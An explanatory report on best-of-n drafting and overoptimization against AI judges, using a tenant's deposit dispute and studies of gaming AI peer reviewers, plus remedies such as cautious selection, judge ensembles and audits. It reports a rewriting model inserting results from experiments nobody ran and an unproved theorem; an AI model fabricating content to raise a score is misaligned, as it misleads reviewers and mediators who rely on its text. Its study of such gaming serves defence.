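More capable models could make the unearned share larger or smaller. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as accuracy rises, but more accurate models also make fewer mistakes. If the error correlation in the worked example rose from 0.5 to 0.8 with no change in accuracy, the unearned share would grow from 33% to 44%. If the judges' error variance also fell by half, the share would be 29%.

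## When does choosing among drafts become gaming?

Choosing among drafts becomes gaming once it raises the judge's score without raising the quality that the score should measure. Selection reaches that point before quality starts to fall, so a party can game a judge with a statement that is no worse than an ordinary one. But nobody can tell from a single filed statement whether selection has passed that point. The only test a mediator can apply to a single statement today is whether it contains a false claim.

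### Five possible lines

Of the tenant's four drafts, A gives only dates and sums, B adds the lease clause, C is a longer version of B, and D adds the false claim that the flat was spotless. The proxy judge's scores rise from A to D, while the housing adviser rates B highest and D lowest. The table applies five possible definitions of gaming to three choices the tenant could make.

| Gaming begins when | B instead of A | C instead of B | D instead of B |
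|---|---|---|---|
| Quality falls | No | Yes | Yes |
| The score rises and quality does not | No | Yes | Yes |
| The score rises on the same facts and arguments | No | Yes | No |
| The filed draft contains a false claim | No | No | Yes |
| The party knowingly uses a flaw of the judge or breaks a rule | No | Depends on the tenant | Depends on the tenant |

The top two rows give the same answers in this small example, but they differ when the number of drafts grows gradually, because quality stops rising before it falls. In the earlier worked example with the stronger proxy judge, going from 64 drafts to 147 raises quality by only 0.01, while the expected top score rises by about 0.3 standard deviations. The 83 extra drafts bring the tenant almost nothing except a higher score, yet quality has not started to fall. With a judge for which quality levels off and never falls, the tenant could keep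 adding drafts indefinitely and gain only a higher score.

This order holds when each number of drafts is compared with a slightly smaller one. A party who compares the result with a single unselected draft will notice the problem much later. With the weaker judge in the same example, quality peaks at about six drafts, but the chosen statement remains better than an unselected one until about 147 drafts.

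A rule against any unearned gain would be far too strict. In the worked example on shared errors, a third of the gain in the actual judge's score was unearned at every number of drafts, including two. Such a rule would stop a lawyer from asking a colleague which of two openings reads better.

Checking only whether the facts and arguments changed would miss D, which scores higher because it adds a claim. It would also flag a draft that puts the same facts in a clearer order, which may help a mediator understand the case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about peer review in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records. If a score changes while the science stays fixed, the evaluator is sensitive to presentation, but the change alone doesn't show whether the cause was manipulation or clearer writing.

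A ban on false claims rules out D but allows C. It also has little to do with selection, because a tenant who writes only one draft still breaks it if that draft is dishonest.

The last way to draw the line depends on what the tenant knew. A tenant who files the top-scoring draft without reading it unknowingly benefits from the judge's bias toward confident claims. Another tenant could file the same draft after noticing the word "spotless" and remembering that the carpet wasn't. Many people would blame only the second tenant, but the effect on the mediator is the same.

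### Improvement and gaming in strategic classification

Strategic classification is a branch of computer science that studies how people respond when they know that a rule will be used to make a decision about them. Early work treated these responses as a threat. *Strategic Classification* (2015) defines gaming as using methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give someone an unintended advantage.

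*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) points out, however, that some responses to evaluation are worth encouraging. A student facing a test can learn the material or learn tricks that work only on that test format. A job applicant can study subjects useful for the job or memorize answers found online. Either kind of effort may raise the score, but the evaluator wants only the kind that also raises ability.

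Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this into a formal definition. For a given decision rule:

improvement = average true quality after people respond to the rule − average true quality before

The rule encourages improvement if the result is positive, and gaming if it is zero or negative. By this definition, a rule that raises the score without changing quality encourages gaming.

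Applying the definition requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues describe a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more will improve. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise an applicant's score without improving their skill. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in its past data in both cases.

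Whether the tenant's choice of draft is gaming also depends on what "true quality" means. Here it means the quality of the statement, so choosing B over A is a real improvement. If it meant the merit of the claim, every gain from selection would be gaming, because no choice of draft can change whether the carpet is stained. The quality of the statement suits a dispute better, because a mediator who learns of the lease clause can propose a fairer figure even though the merits of the claim haven't changed.

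A rule that rewards a sign of quality, rather than quality itself, can still lead to improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that this can happen when improving quality makes the sign easier to produce. For example, a mediator who favours numbered exhibits might prompt tenants to look for their receipts. Best-of-n drafting has no such benefit by itself, because the assistant only chooses among finished texts and no one gathers more evidence.

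The definition also counts mixed cases as improvement. For example, if a statement gets better but a third of its gain in the judge's score doesn't reflect that improvement, the judge overestimates how much better the statement is.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling behavior "gaming" usually means judging it morally from the evaluator's point of view. They cite others who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a decision rule treats them, whether or not they improve. A tenant facing an opaque AI mediator could reasonably claim that interest.

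### What AI peer review has measured

Peer review is the best-measured case of writers adapting their texts to AI judges. Researchers can give an AI reviewer two differently worded versions of the same research and compare the scores. The setting is also realistic, since detection software labelled 21% of 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated.

That figure appears in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which also tested the simplest kind of adaptation, a single rewrite. A language model rewrote each paper using its AI review, and an AI reviewer scored the new version. The test involved no selection among versions. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewers, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about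 $0.25.

Baumann and colleagues inspected five rewritten papers, picked at random from those that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but the model had added a section of accuracy figures to one paper, from experiments that nobody had run, and a new theorem without a proof to another. Five papers with large gains can't show how often this happens. Both cases resemble draft D, since the model added unsupported content that nobody had explicitly asked for.

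Baumann and colleagues address the objection that rewriting improves papers. They reply that the process adds no experiments, has no human oversight and serves the AI reviewer's preferences. They also found that rewriting added 78% more hedging words and 45% more words of emphasis than it removed. These counts show that the style changed, but they don't measure quality, so some of the 0.45 points may reflect clearer writing.

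Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested repeated selection on 80 rejected papers, changing only the abstracts. They compared rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and overstating the paper's claims. For each strategy, they ran five rounds in which a model usually wrote four versions, an AI reviewer scored them, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher.

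The strongest results come from what the researchers call an "ensemble", which takes the best result from the three strategies. Each strategy's result is already the best of at least 20 rewrites, so an ensemble result is the best of at least 60. These were not independent drafts, because later rewrites built on earlier winners.

The ensemble raised the average rating of more than 60% of the rejected papers, and the increase was statistically significant for about 38%. If the researchers picked the best strategy using the same reviews they used to measure success, luck alone could produce some increase in up to three quarters of papers, so the first figure is weak evidence of a real effect. The 38% is much more convincing, because luck could produce a significant increase in at most about 15%.

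The reported gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini include only the papers whose ratings rose significantly. Spread over all 80 papers, those gains would add roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points to the average rating.

Writing a new abstract worked best for raising the AI reviewers' ratings, and overstating the claims had no general advantage. Even rewording meant to preserve the meaning raised some ratings. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the methods and results hadn't changed.

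For accepted papers, Li and colleagues tested only the new-abstract strategy, using 20 papers from *Nature Communications*. Ratings rose significantly for four papers with Gemini and for one with GPT 5.4 Mini. A 5% significance test would produce one such rise in 20 by chance. The abstract also makes up a smaller share of these longer papers, so the results don't show that better research is harder to misjudge.

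The largest gains came from repeatedly revising the whole presentation. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a model read the AI reviews of a paper, revised how the paper described its work, obtained new reviews, and kept the revision only if the new reviews were more favourable. It did this for up to eight rounds and was told not to change the experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. The benchmark contained over 500 recent papers. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

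Yang and colleagues also ran a single rewrite on a subset of the papers, so the two procedures can be compared directly.

| AI reviewer | Gain from one rewrite | Gain from the full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

The loop gained more than four times as much, and luck explains little of this. An AI reviewer's repeated scores for the same paper differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so picking the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions would add about 0.2 points at most.

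One paper's AI review score rose after a revision from 3 out of 10, a rejection, to 6, just above the acceptance threshold. Both versions proposed the same new measure and tested it on two datasets with five methods. The first review listed six weaknesses. In the later review, three were gone and three were milder, although according to the study the revision had resolved none of them. The reviewer first criticized the use of only two datasets, then praised the experiments as comprehensive after the revision described the datasets more favourably.

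None of these studies tests best-of-n drafting on its own. Baumann and colleagues used no selection, while the other two combined selection with repeated rewriting. Choosing once among 16 independent drafts might produce gains between those of a single rewrite and those of repeated rewriting with selection, but nobody has measured this for peer review.

### Did the content stay the same?

Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. Only 20 pairs had the same scientific content by the study's threshold. The annotators rated the similarity of the experimental setup at 1.93 out of 2, but that of the conclusions and main claims at 0.97.

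The evidence in the papers therefore stayed nearly the same, while the claims about it often changed. Some of the 1.21-point gain probably came from stronger claims. Any revision that claimed more than the evidence supported is closer to draft D than to draft C.

The audit also shows that a rule based on unchanged content is hard to apply. Yang and colleagues tried to hold the science fixed and had the source files of both versions, but by their own measure they failed in a third of the pairs. They conclude that the same edit can clarify a paper or manipulate its reviewer, depending on whether the new description fits the research. Someone who sees only the wording can't tell whether an edit clarifies or manipulates.

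### When a second AI reviewer agrees

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, reach a more favourable conclusion about revising papers for an AI reviewer. Their system revised 30 ICLR papers, 25 rejected and five borderline, over five rounds. It changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote each paper in response to reviews. The AI reviewer saw only the current version in each round.

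The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. The average from Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system that did not guide the revisions, rose from 5.50 to 6.15 under the same best-revision rule. Vats and colleagues infer that the revisions improved the papers rather than merely fitting them to one reviewer.

Some of the improvement was probably real. The system ran experiments that reviewers had asked for, so it changed the evidence as well as how the evidence was described. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 concerns about the originality or importance of the idea. Real experimental work would produce that pattern. If the system had only learned to please the reviewer, more of the complaints about originality might have disappeared too.

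But the headline gain depends heavily on counting each paper's best revision. Vats and colleagues publish the full score histories of ten randomly chosen papers. The scores, which come from their own reviewer, average as follows.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| All five revisions | 5.5 |
| Final revision | 5.8 |
| Best-scoring revision | 6.6 |

For these ten papers, the best revision beat the original by 1.3 points and the final one by 0.5. Picking the highest of five noisy scores would produce a gain even if the revisions were no better than the originals. Some of Stanford Reviewer's gain may have the same cause.

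We can't tell from Stanford Reviewer's agreement how much of the remaining gain reflects quality, because a second AI judge also gives higher scores wherever it shares the first judge's mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' study, papers revised to score higher with one model gained an average of 0.88 points when a different model reviewed them, or 62% of the 1.42 points they gained from the original reviewer. In the *AppliedScientist* study, the second reviewer's gain was 56% of the first's. The share of the gain that carried over was about the same whether the revisions included new experiments or changed only the presentation.

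The table puts the four studies side by side. They used different papers and reviewers, so small differences between the gains mean little.

| Study | What changed | Procedure | Gain out of 10 | Gain averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole text | One rewrite | 0.45 | All papers |
| Li and colleagues | Abstract | Repeated selection, then the best of three strategies | 0.88–1.31 | Papers with significant gains |
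| Yang and colleagues | Presentation | Loop of up to eight rounds | 1.21 | All papers |
| Vats and colleagues | Experiments, code and text | Five rounds, best version counted | 1.16 | All papers |

Blind ratings by experts in each paper's field would be better evidence of improvement, but Vats and colleagues did not collect any for the revised papers.

### The mock-judge defence

People have long rehearsed before stand-in judges and kept what worked. Lawyers argue appeals in front of colleagues, trial teams test their openings on mock juries, and applicants practise for interviews. Few people think a party has a duty to submit an average draft. When a tenant sends a mediator the best of several drafts, the mediator can still read all of it and the landlord can respond to it.

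Defenders of best-of-n drafting can also answer the objection that the AI judge shares errors with the real audience. Mock juries and real juries share errors too, such as favouring a confident speaker, so human rehearsal has always exploited some of the audience's mistakes. If exploiting shared errors makes best-of-n drafting gaming, much of ordinary advocacy is gaming too. Also, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have no way to rehearse except with an AI judge.

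Critics can reply that best-of-n drafting differs from rehearsal in cost, scale and similarity to the judge.

Rehearsal takes hours of other people's time, while 64 scored drafts might cost the tenant $2.60. The low cost matters because it changes what people choose to work on. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve with a known amount of effort or try a manipulation that takes less effort but might fail. Those close to the decision threshold choose the manipulation. In peer review, it cost about $1 and took five minutes to optimize a paper's abstract, while revising the paper with new experiments cost about $65 and took nine hours. An author just below the acceptance threshold therefore has a reason to start with the abstract.

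Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if people can shift effort from useful work to something else and score at least as well, no scoring rule based on the same visible features can reliably encourage the useful work. For example, if a tenant can gain as much from an hour of generating drafts as from an hour of looking for dated photographs, they have little reason to look for the photographs.

The cost argument also has a weakness, because larger budgets may still buy an advantage. Rehearsal is fairer when it is cheap enough for everyone to use, and $2.60 excludes few people. But when Li and colleagues ran 50 rounds instead of five on one paper that had improved little in the shorter run, its rating rose by about another point.

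The scale of selection and the similarity between AI judges are stronger objections, and each increases the effect of the other. In Baumann and colleagues' 60 papers, two human reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.49 for two AI reviewers. One model's scores therefore predict another's fairly well, and much better than a colleague's predict an unknown human reviewer's. If these correlations also held among drafts of a single text, then by the earlier formula, letting a colleague pick the best of three drafts would raise a human judge's score by 0.12 standard deviations. Letting a model pick the best of 64 would raise an AI judge's score by 1.15, almost ten times as much. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the correlations come from a small sample and are probably lower among drafts of one text.

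Because models are similar, the same mistakes can also affect many cases. Baumann and colleagues point out that a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, whereas a rewriting method that works on one model tends to work on others. If thousands of tenants select drafts with similar models, they will push similar mediators in the same direction.

A good mock judge also explains what was unconvincing, so the advocate may drop a weak argument or look for a missing document. A bare score gives the tenant no reason to do either. A colleague who knew about the carpet would have objected to draft D.

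The defence shows that the tenant does nothing wrong by comparing drafts, as long as the tenant reads the chosen one and corrects any errors. It doesn't show that the mediator should trust the resulting advantage. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who divides test preparation into seven types, from working more effectively to cheating. Coaching is listed just before cheating, and best-of-n drafting mostly resembles coaching. It can be honest and still make the score a worse guide to what the judge is meant to assess.

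### Which line can anyone apply?

No published experiment appears to have tested best-of-n drafting with an AI mediator or arbitrator. The peer-review studies show that AI judges can reward presentation, but the submissions in those studies faced no opponent, whereas a mediator also hears from the other side. A mediator such as Adri would also replace some of the chosen wording with its own summaries. The gains from choosing among drafts could therefore be much smaller in a deposit dispute than in peer review.

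A provider that ran the test described earlier, in which a held-out judge rates many drafts for a known case, could learn that an assistant usually stops improving statements after, say, 16 drafts. That result would be a sound basis for judging the assistant, but not for deciding whether a particular tenant had gamed the mediator, since that tenant's 16th draft might happen to be excellent.

The mediator never sees the discarded drafts, so it can't check whether only the wording changed. Even with both versions, Yang and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 83% of pairs. Proving that a party knowingly used a flaw would require a record of what the party saw and why they chose the draft. It is easier to show that a party broke a rule, if one exists. Many conferences prohibit hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but no current conference policy prohibits visible changes of the kind Yang and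 colleagues studied.

A false claim is different because the mediator can look for it in the filed statement without knowing how many drafts the tenant wrote or what the tenant intended. The landlord's photographs would expose the false claim in D, but they wouldn't help with C, which has no false claim and still scores higher than it deserves. And if the chosen draft misreports a promise the landlord made at the viewing, the mediator may have no evidence to check the claim against.

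## What can a judge or mediator do about selected drafts?

Most published remedies for overoptimization are designed for someone who is choosing among drafts and wants the best text, but has only an imperfect judge to find it. A party who only wants to win has a different aim, and a mediator who receives one finished statement can't apply these remedies. But the mediator controls the procedure, including who judges, what form statements take and who may reply.

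### Methods for someone who wants quality

The simplest remedy is to stop at a modest number of drafts. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses test drafts that have both the proxy judge's scores and ratings of true quality to estimate how expected quality changes with the number of drafts, n, and to find the n at which it stops rising. It can also tune a softer rule that picks each draft with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where a small λ makes the choice nearly random. In a test with small reward models and 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests, the tuned soft rule reached the peak quality and avoided the later decline. When higher proxy scores always meant lower true quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

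Huang and colleagues limit how much any draft can benefit from a high score. Their method gives each draft this weight:

weight = max(0, (score − c) / β)

The user sets β, and a larger value means more caution. The method finds the cutoff c that makes the average weight 1, and picks a draft with a probability roughly proportional to its weight. For the tenant's four drafts, with scores of 6.0, 7.5, 7.9 and 8.6 and β = 1, the cutoff is 6.67. It never picks draft A, and it picks B 21% of the time and C 31%. It picks D, which contains the false claim, 48% of the time, whereas best-of-four would always pick it.

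This raises expected quality from 5.0 to 6.4 by the housing adviser's ratings. That is still below the 6.7 average for a random draft, so caution reduces the damage from a bad judge without making the judge useful. The advantage over best-of-n grows with the number of drafts, because best-of-n can make a flawed text up to n times as likely, while the limit here depends on β and the scoring scale, not on n.

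Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, with 8,192 answers per problem from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the cautious method by using its best β for each task.

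Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it restrains all high-scoring drafts alike. Their alternative lowers the scores of unusual drafts only:

1. The language model writes ordinary answers to a set of training questions.
2. A small network learns to predict how the reward model represents those answers internally.
3. For each new draft, the network makes the same prediction. A large error indicates that the draft is unlike the ordinary answers.
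4. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the draft's score and picks the draft with the highest result.

They tested it with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Question set | Score alone, best n | Score alone, n = 512 | Score and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
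|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most ordinary answer worked best at 512 drafts. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wordy and wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty dropped it to 996th place.

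The penalty might not help the tenant much. A claim that the flat was spotless is common in deposit statements, so a detector of unusual text could miss it. Jinnai and colleagues instead add a bonus for a draft's average similarity to the other drafts. Their method outperformed best-of-n in a wide range of their tests, but it might not help the tenant much either, because a draft can contain a falsehood and otherwise resemble the rest.

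### Why a party might not use them

A party who wants to win would tune these methods to the mediator's rating. In an earlier example, the proxy judge ranked 95% of possible statements perfectly, but the top-scoring 5% all contained the false claim and had a true quality of 0. Suppose the mediator judges honest statements correctly, but gives a statement with the false claim full marks (1) after missing the claim and 0 after noticing it.

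| Chance that the mediator misses the claim | Best number of drafts for winning | True quality of the filed statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 14 | 0.43 |
| 100% | No limit | Approaches 0 |

An unselected draft has an average quality of 0.45. If the mediator always catches the claim, choosing from four drafts is best for both the party and the statement's true quality. If the mediator misses it 80% of the time, the party does best by choosing from 14 drafts, and the result is worse than an unselected draft.

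So a party has reason to be cautious only to the extent that the mediator catches what the proxy judge misses. Better checking can therefore also improve statements before anyone files them, because it reduces the amount of selection that benefits a party.

### Several judges instead of one

Researchers have tested combinations of judges mainly as tools for choosing drafts. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement. In the invented example below, five judges score two of the tenant's drafts, and the variance is multiplied by 0.5.

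| Draft | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.3, 7.4, 7.5, 7.6, 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.49 |
| D, if the judges disagree | 5.6, 6.0, 9.0, 9.4, 9.5 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 6.41 |
| D, if all overrate it | 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.7, 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.59 |

When the judges disagree about D, the average still picks it, while the other two rules pick B. All three rules pick D when all five judges overrate it.

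Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with the two conservative rules, even with 12,500 drafts and a quarter of the training labels reversed. Averaging did lead to overoptimization with the reversed labels. Ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with preferences from human raters. They trained 25 reward models of each size, some of which shared their initial training on general text and differed only in later training. Reward models with different initial training chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. They also gave much lower scores to each other's top choices than reward models with the same initial training did. For summaries, the chosen text beat an unselected one 85.3%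 of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their initial training, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't.

Even the more varied ensembles had weaknesses that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a writing model against one, about half of its answers to requests for help were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Its summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. These changes came from training, so best-of-n would probably produce smaller ones. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning for texts near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but that far from that data all the members can make the same wrong guess.

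This problem may be more common in ensembles designed to use less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions whose members share most of one network, which probably makes their errors more alike.

A mediation provider could use a panel of models as the actual judge. In the three-part model of scores, with an error correlation of 0.39 between any two models, averaging the scores of five judges roughly halves the error variance compared with one judge. But the party's expected unearned gain stays the same, because it comes from errors that the panel shares with the proxy judge, and averaging reduces only the errors that differ between panel members.

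A panel helps more if one member's flag is enough to catch a false claim. If each of five judges misses the claim 80% of the time and their misses are independent, all five miss it only 33% of the time. In the example above, the party's best number of drafts then falls from 14 to 5. If the judges always miss the same claims, the panel is no better than one judge. The panel can also raise more false alarms than a single judge would. If each member wrongly flags 5% of honest statements independently, the panel flags 23% of them.

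Agreement within a panel of judges doesn't show that the panel is right, so Wahi recommends testing whether a trick that works on one judge also works on the others. Repeated optimization against the same panel can also expose the blind spots its members share.

### A judge that the party can't rehearse with

A provider can also keep the judging model secret or pick it at random from several, which makes it harder for a party to use a near-copy as its proxy judge. In the earlier example with 16 drafts, a proxy whose errors correlate with the mediator's at 0.9 gives the party an unearned gain of 1.12 points. At a correlation of 0.39, roughly the average for models from different companies, that gain falls to 0.49 points.

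The party could respond by averaging the scores of five different models. Under the same assumptions, this raises the quality of the filed statement from 1.25 to 1.44 points above average and the mediator's score from 1.74 to 2.00. The unearned share stays at 28%. A party facing an unknown judge therefore has a selfish reason to average several models' scores.

Secrecy makes the process less fair. Parties have a legitimate interest in knowing what decides their case and whether it has known biases, and similar cases may get different results from different models. Secrecy also conflicts with rehearsal tools such as the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator. Wahi's general rule is that whoever proposes changes should not get unrestricted feedback from the evaluation that will test those changes. A simulator's provider could follow this rule by limiting simulations per case,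 but that would also make the tool less useful for honest settlement planning.

### Shorter statements and fixed forms

A strict word limit removes the advantage of length. If the tenant and landlord each had 150 words, draft C could not win by repeating B at twice the length. Khan and colleagues set a similar limit in their debates but did not measure how much it helped. A limit does not stop a short false claim like the one in D, and it can hurt a party whose case depends on a complicated sequence of events.

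A model could also turn each statement into a list of claims before the judge weighs it, with the amount at stake, the supporting document and the other side's response next to each claim. The judge would see only the list. Drafts B and C would produce the same entries, while D would include an extra claim with no supporting document.

If wording accounts for half of the variance in a judge's scores among drafts, removing differences in wording leaves about 71% of the standard deviation, so selection can achieve at most about 71% of its previous gain. If all the drafts also make the same claims, almost nothing is left to select. Adri and the AI Arbitrator already remove some of the differences in wording by summarizing the parties' submissions. There appear to be no published tests of whether such summaries reduce the benefit of selection.

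Extraction also has weaknesses. The extracting model may be swayed by a confident tone or omit an important qualification, and parties allowed to correct their summaries can generate many corrections and choose among them. A complete form can also look more reliable than it is. In the tenant's case, it could cite a photograph that shows a different room. Wahi similarly points out that failing an automated format check proves the format is wrong, but passing it is little evidence that the content is correct.

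### Checking evidence and allowing a reply

Verification affects selection most directly when the party's own scoring model has access to the results, as it did with the labelled quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates. A mediation platform could offer the same check on quotations from the lease before filing. This would take little effort, and an invented clause would then count against a draft in the party's own ranking as well as before the mediator.

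When a fact is undocumented, the judge or mediator needs a reply from the other side. A reply to specific extracted claims would probably be more useful than a second free-form statement, which the landlord could also select from 64 drafts. Replies add delay, though, and they help less if one party doesn't understand the process or fails to respond.

### Human audits

A human auditor who sees the original documents can catch errors that all the models share. Auditing every case would remove much of the saving from using AI, but a random sample can show how common a problem is. If an auditor finds no false claims in 60 randomly chosen statements, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all statements contain one that the auditor could detect. The provider should also audit some of the highest-scoring statements, because selecting for high scores makes any flaw that the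 judge overrates more common among them.

Deterring false claims through audits is harder. Suppose a false claim gains a party $100 on average, the provider audits 10% of cases, and auditors catch 70% of false claims. The claim is then unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds $1,429, most of the tenant's $1,800 deposit. A mediator usually can't impose such a penalty. Auditors can still help by giving the provider ratings of true quality, which HedgeTune and the tests described earlier require.

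### Discounting a selected statement

A judge who knows that a party chose the best of several drafts can take that into account. The earlier example of a lone consultant extends to such a judge. Half of all tenants have sound claims. The persuasiveness of their drafts averages 1, and that of the other tenants' drafts averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The judge accepts any claim whose statement has a persuasiveness above a cutoff. The table shows how often the judge is right.

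| | Judge expects one draft | Judge expects 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Party writes one draft | 69% | 55% |
| Party writes 16 drafts | 50% | 83% |

A judge who expects 16 drafts raises the cutoff from 0.5 to about 2.2. If that expectation is correct, the judge does better than with single drafts, because selection again reduces the role of luck. But the higher cutoff is very unfair to an honest tenant who writes only one statement. Even with a sound claim, that tenant wins only 12% of the time.

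Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study the general problem in *Strategic Sample Selection* by comparing random observations with the same number that someone picked as the highest from a larger set. If the noise is normally distributed, selection always helps a decision-maker who knows the observations were selected. The 2018 working version shows that selection always hurts if the noise is exponential.

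In the example, if the noise is exponential with the same standard deviation, a fully informed judge is right 82% of the time with single drafts and 68% with the best of 16. Exponential noise has a firm lower limit, so a sound claim never produces a draft below a certain strength. Any draft weaker than that must come from an unsound claim, and selection removes those drafts.

For a single observation, whether more selection helps the judge depends on F(x), the probability that the noise is below x. More selection helps if log(−log F(x)) is concave, meaning its slope never increases, and hurts if it is convex. The Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, is the boundary case where selection makes no difference. Nobody seems to have measured which case applies to drafts of legal statements.

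Di Tillio and colleagues also find that uncertainty about the amount of selection tends to harm the judge. Unexpected selection can still help a judge who starts out strongly inclined to reject, because it may rescue more sound claims than unsound ones.

Tolerating some selection can encourage parties to gather evidence. The working version describes a decision-maker who benefits from accepting only a small sample, letting the other side choose it, and refusing to look at more. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* compares this to an examiner who lets a candidate choose questions from a larger batch. A short word limit could work the same way if it led the tenant to look through ten photographs for the two most useful.

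The theory fits photographs better than drafts because it assumes that a party selects among genuine observations. Writing 16 drafts of the same facts adds no new evidence, and some drafts may contain inventions, such as a false claim about the carpet, that a discount for selection can't correct.

### Could a mediator require parties to disclose n?

Parties may have a reason to disclose how many drafts they wrote. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution and the judge correctly expects selection, the selecting side gains nothing and loses whatever it spent on selecting. They call this a rat race, and the selecting side would be better off if it could commit not to select.

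Such a commitment is hard to enforce for text. The tenant could generate 64 drafts on another service for a few dollars, paste the best one into the mediator's form and declare that n = 1. A tribunal that can demand records could ask for logs, but it would have to know which services the tenant used, and the inquiry could easily cost more than the deposit. Without enforcement, a disclosure rule would mainly penalize people who answer honestly.

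Even an honest answer would understate the selection if the assistant chose paragraph by paragraph or selected among candidates without telling its user.

It would be more practical for the provider to give both sides the same drafting tool with, say, 16 scored drafts. Either side could still generate more drafts elsewhere, but doing so would cause less harm. In the earlier example of two opposing statements, the correct side wins 11% of the time when it has one draft against the other side's 64, and about 73% of the time when it has 16. The provider would need to score the drafts for accuracy and support in the evidence, because scoring them with a copy of the judging model would lead both sides to exploit that model's errors.

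### When the mediator selects drafts

Mediators can overoptimize too. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, helps groups find common ground on contested questions. It generates candidate group statements, predicts how much the members would approve of each one, and ranks them by that prediction. This is best-of-n selection with predicted approval as the proxy score.

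If the prediction model overrates some feature, such as vague language that seems to offend nobody, actual approval could peak and then fall as the number of candidates grows. No one appears to have published a test of this.

Approval is also only an indirect measure of a good agreement. A landlord and tenant might both approve of a sentence about "fair wear" and later disagree about what it requires either of them to pay. Suppose predicted approval correlates at 0.6 with actual approval, actual approval correlates at 0.5 with the quality of the agreement, and predicted approval is related to quality only through actual approval. If all three are normally distributed, choosing the best of 16 candidates raises actual approval by 1.06 standard deviations on average, but quality by 0.53.

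The cautious selection methods suit a mediator better than a party, because the mediator wants a proposal that works. A mediator can also calibrate these methods by asking the participants to rate a few candidates, including some that the prediction model ranked lower, and using the ratings to choose how many candidates to generate. In a deposit dispute, a proposal should at least state the sum, the deadline and who pays, so that the parties are rating the same agreement.
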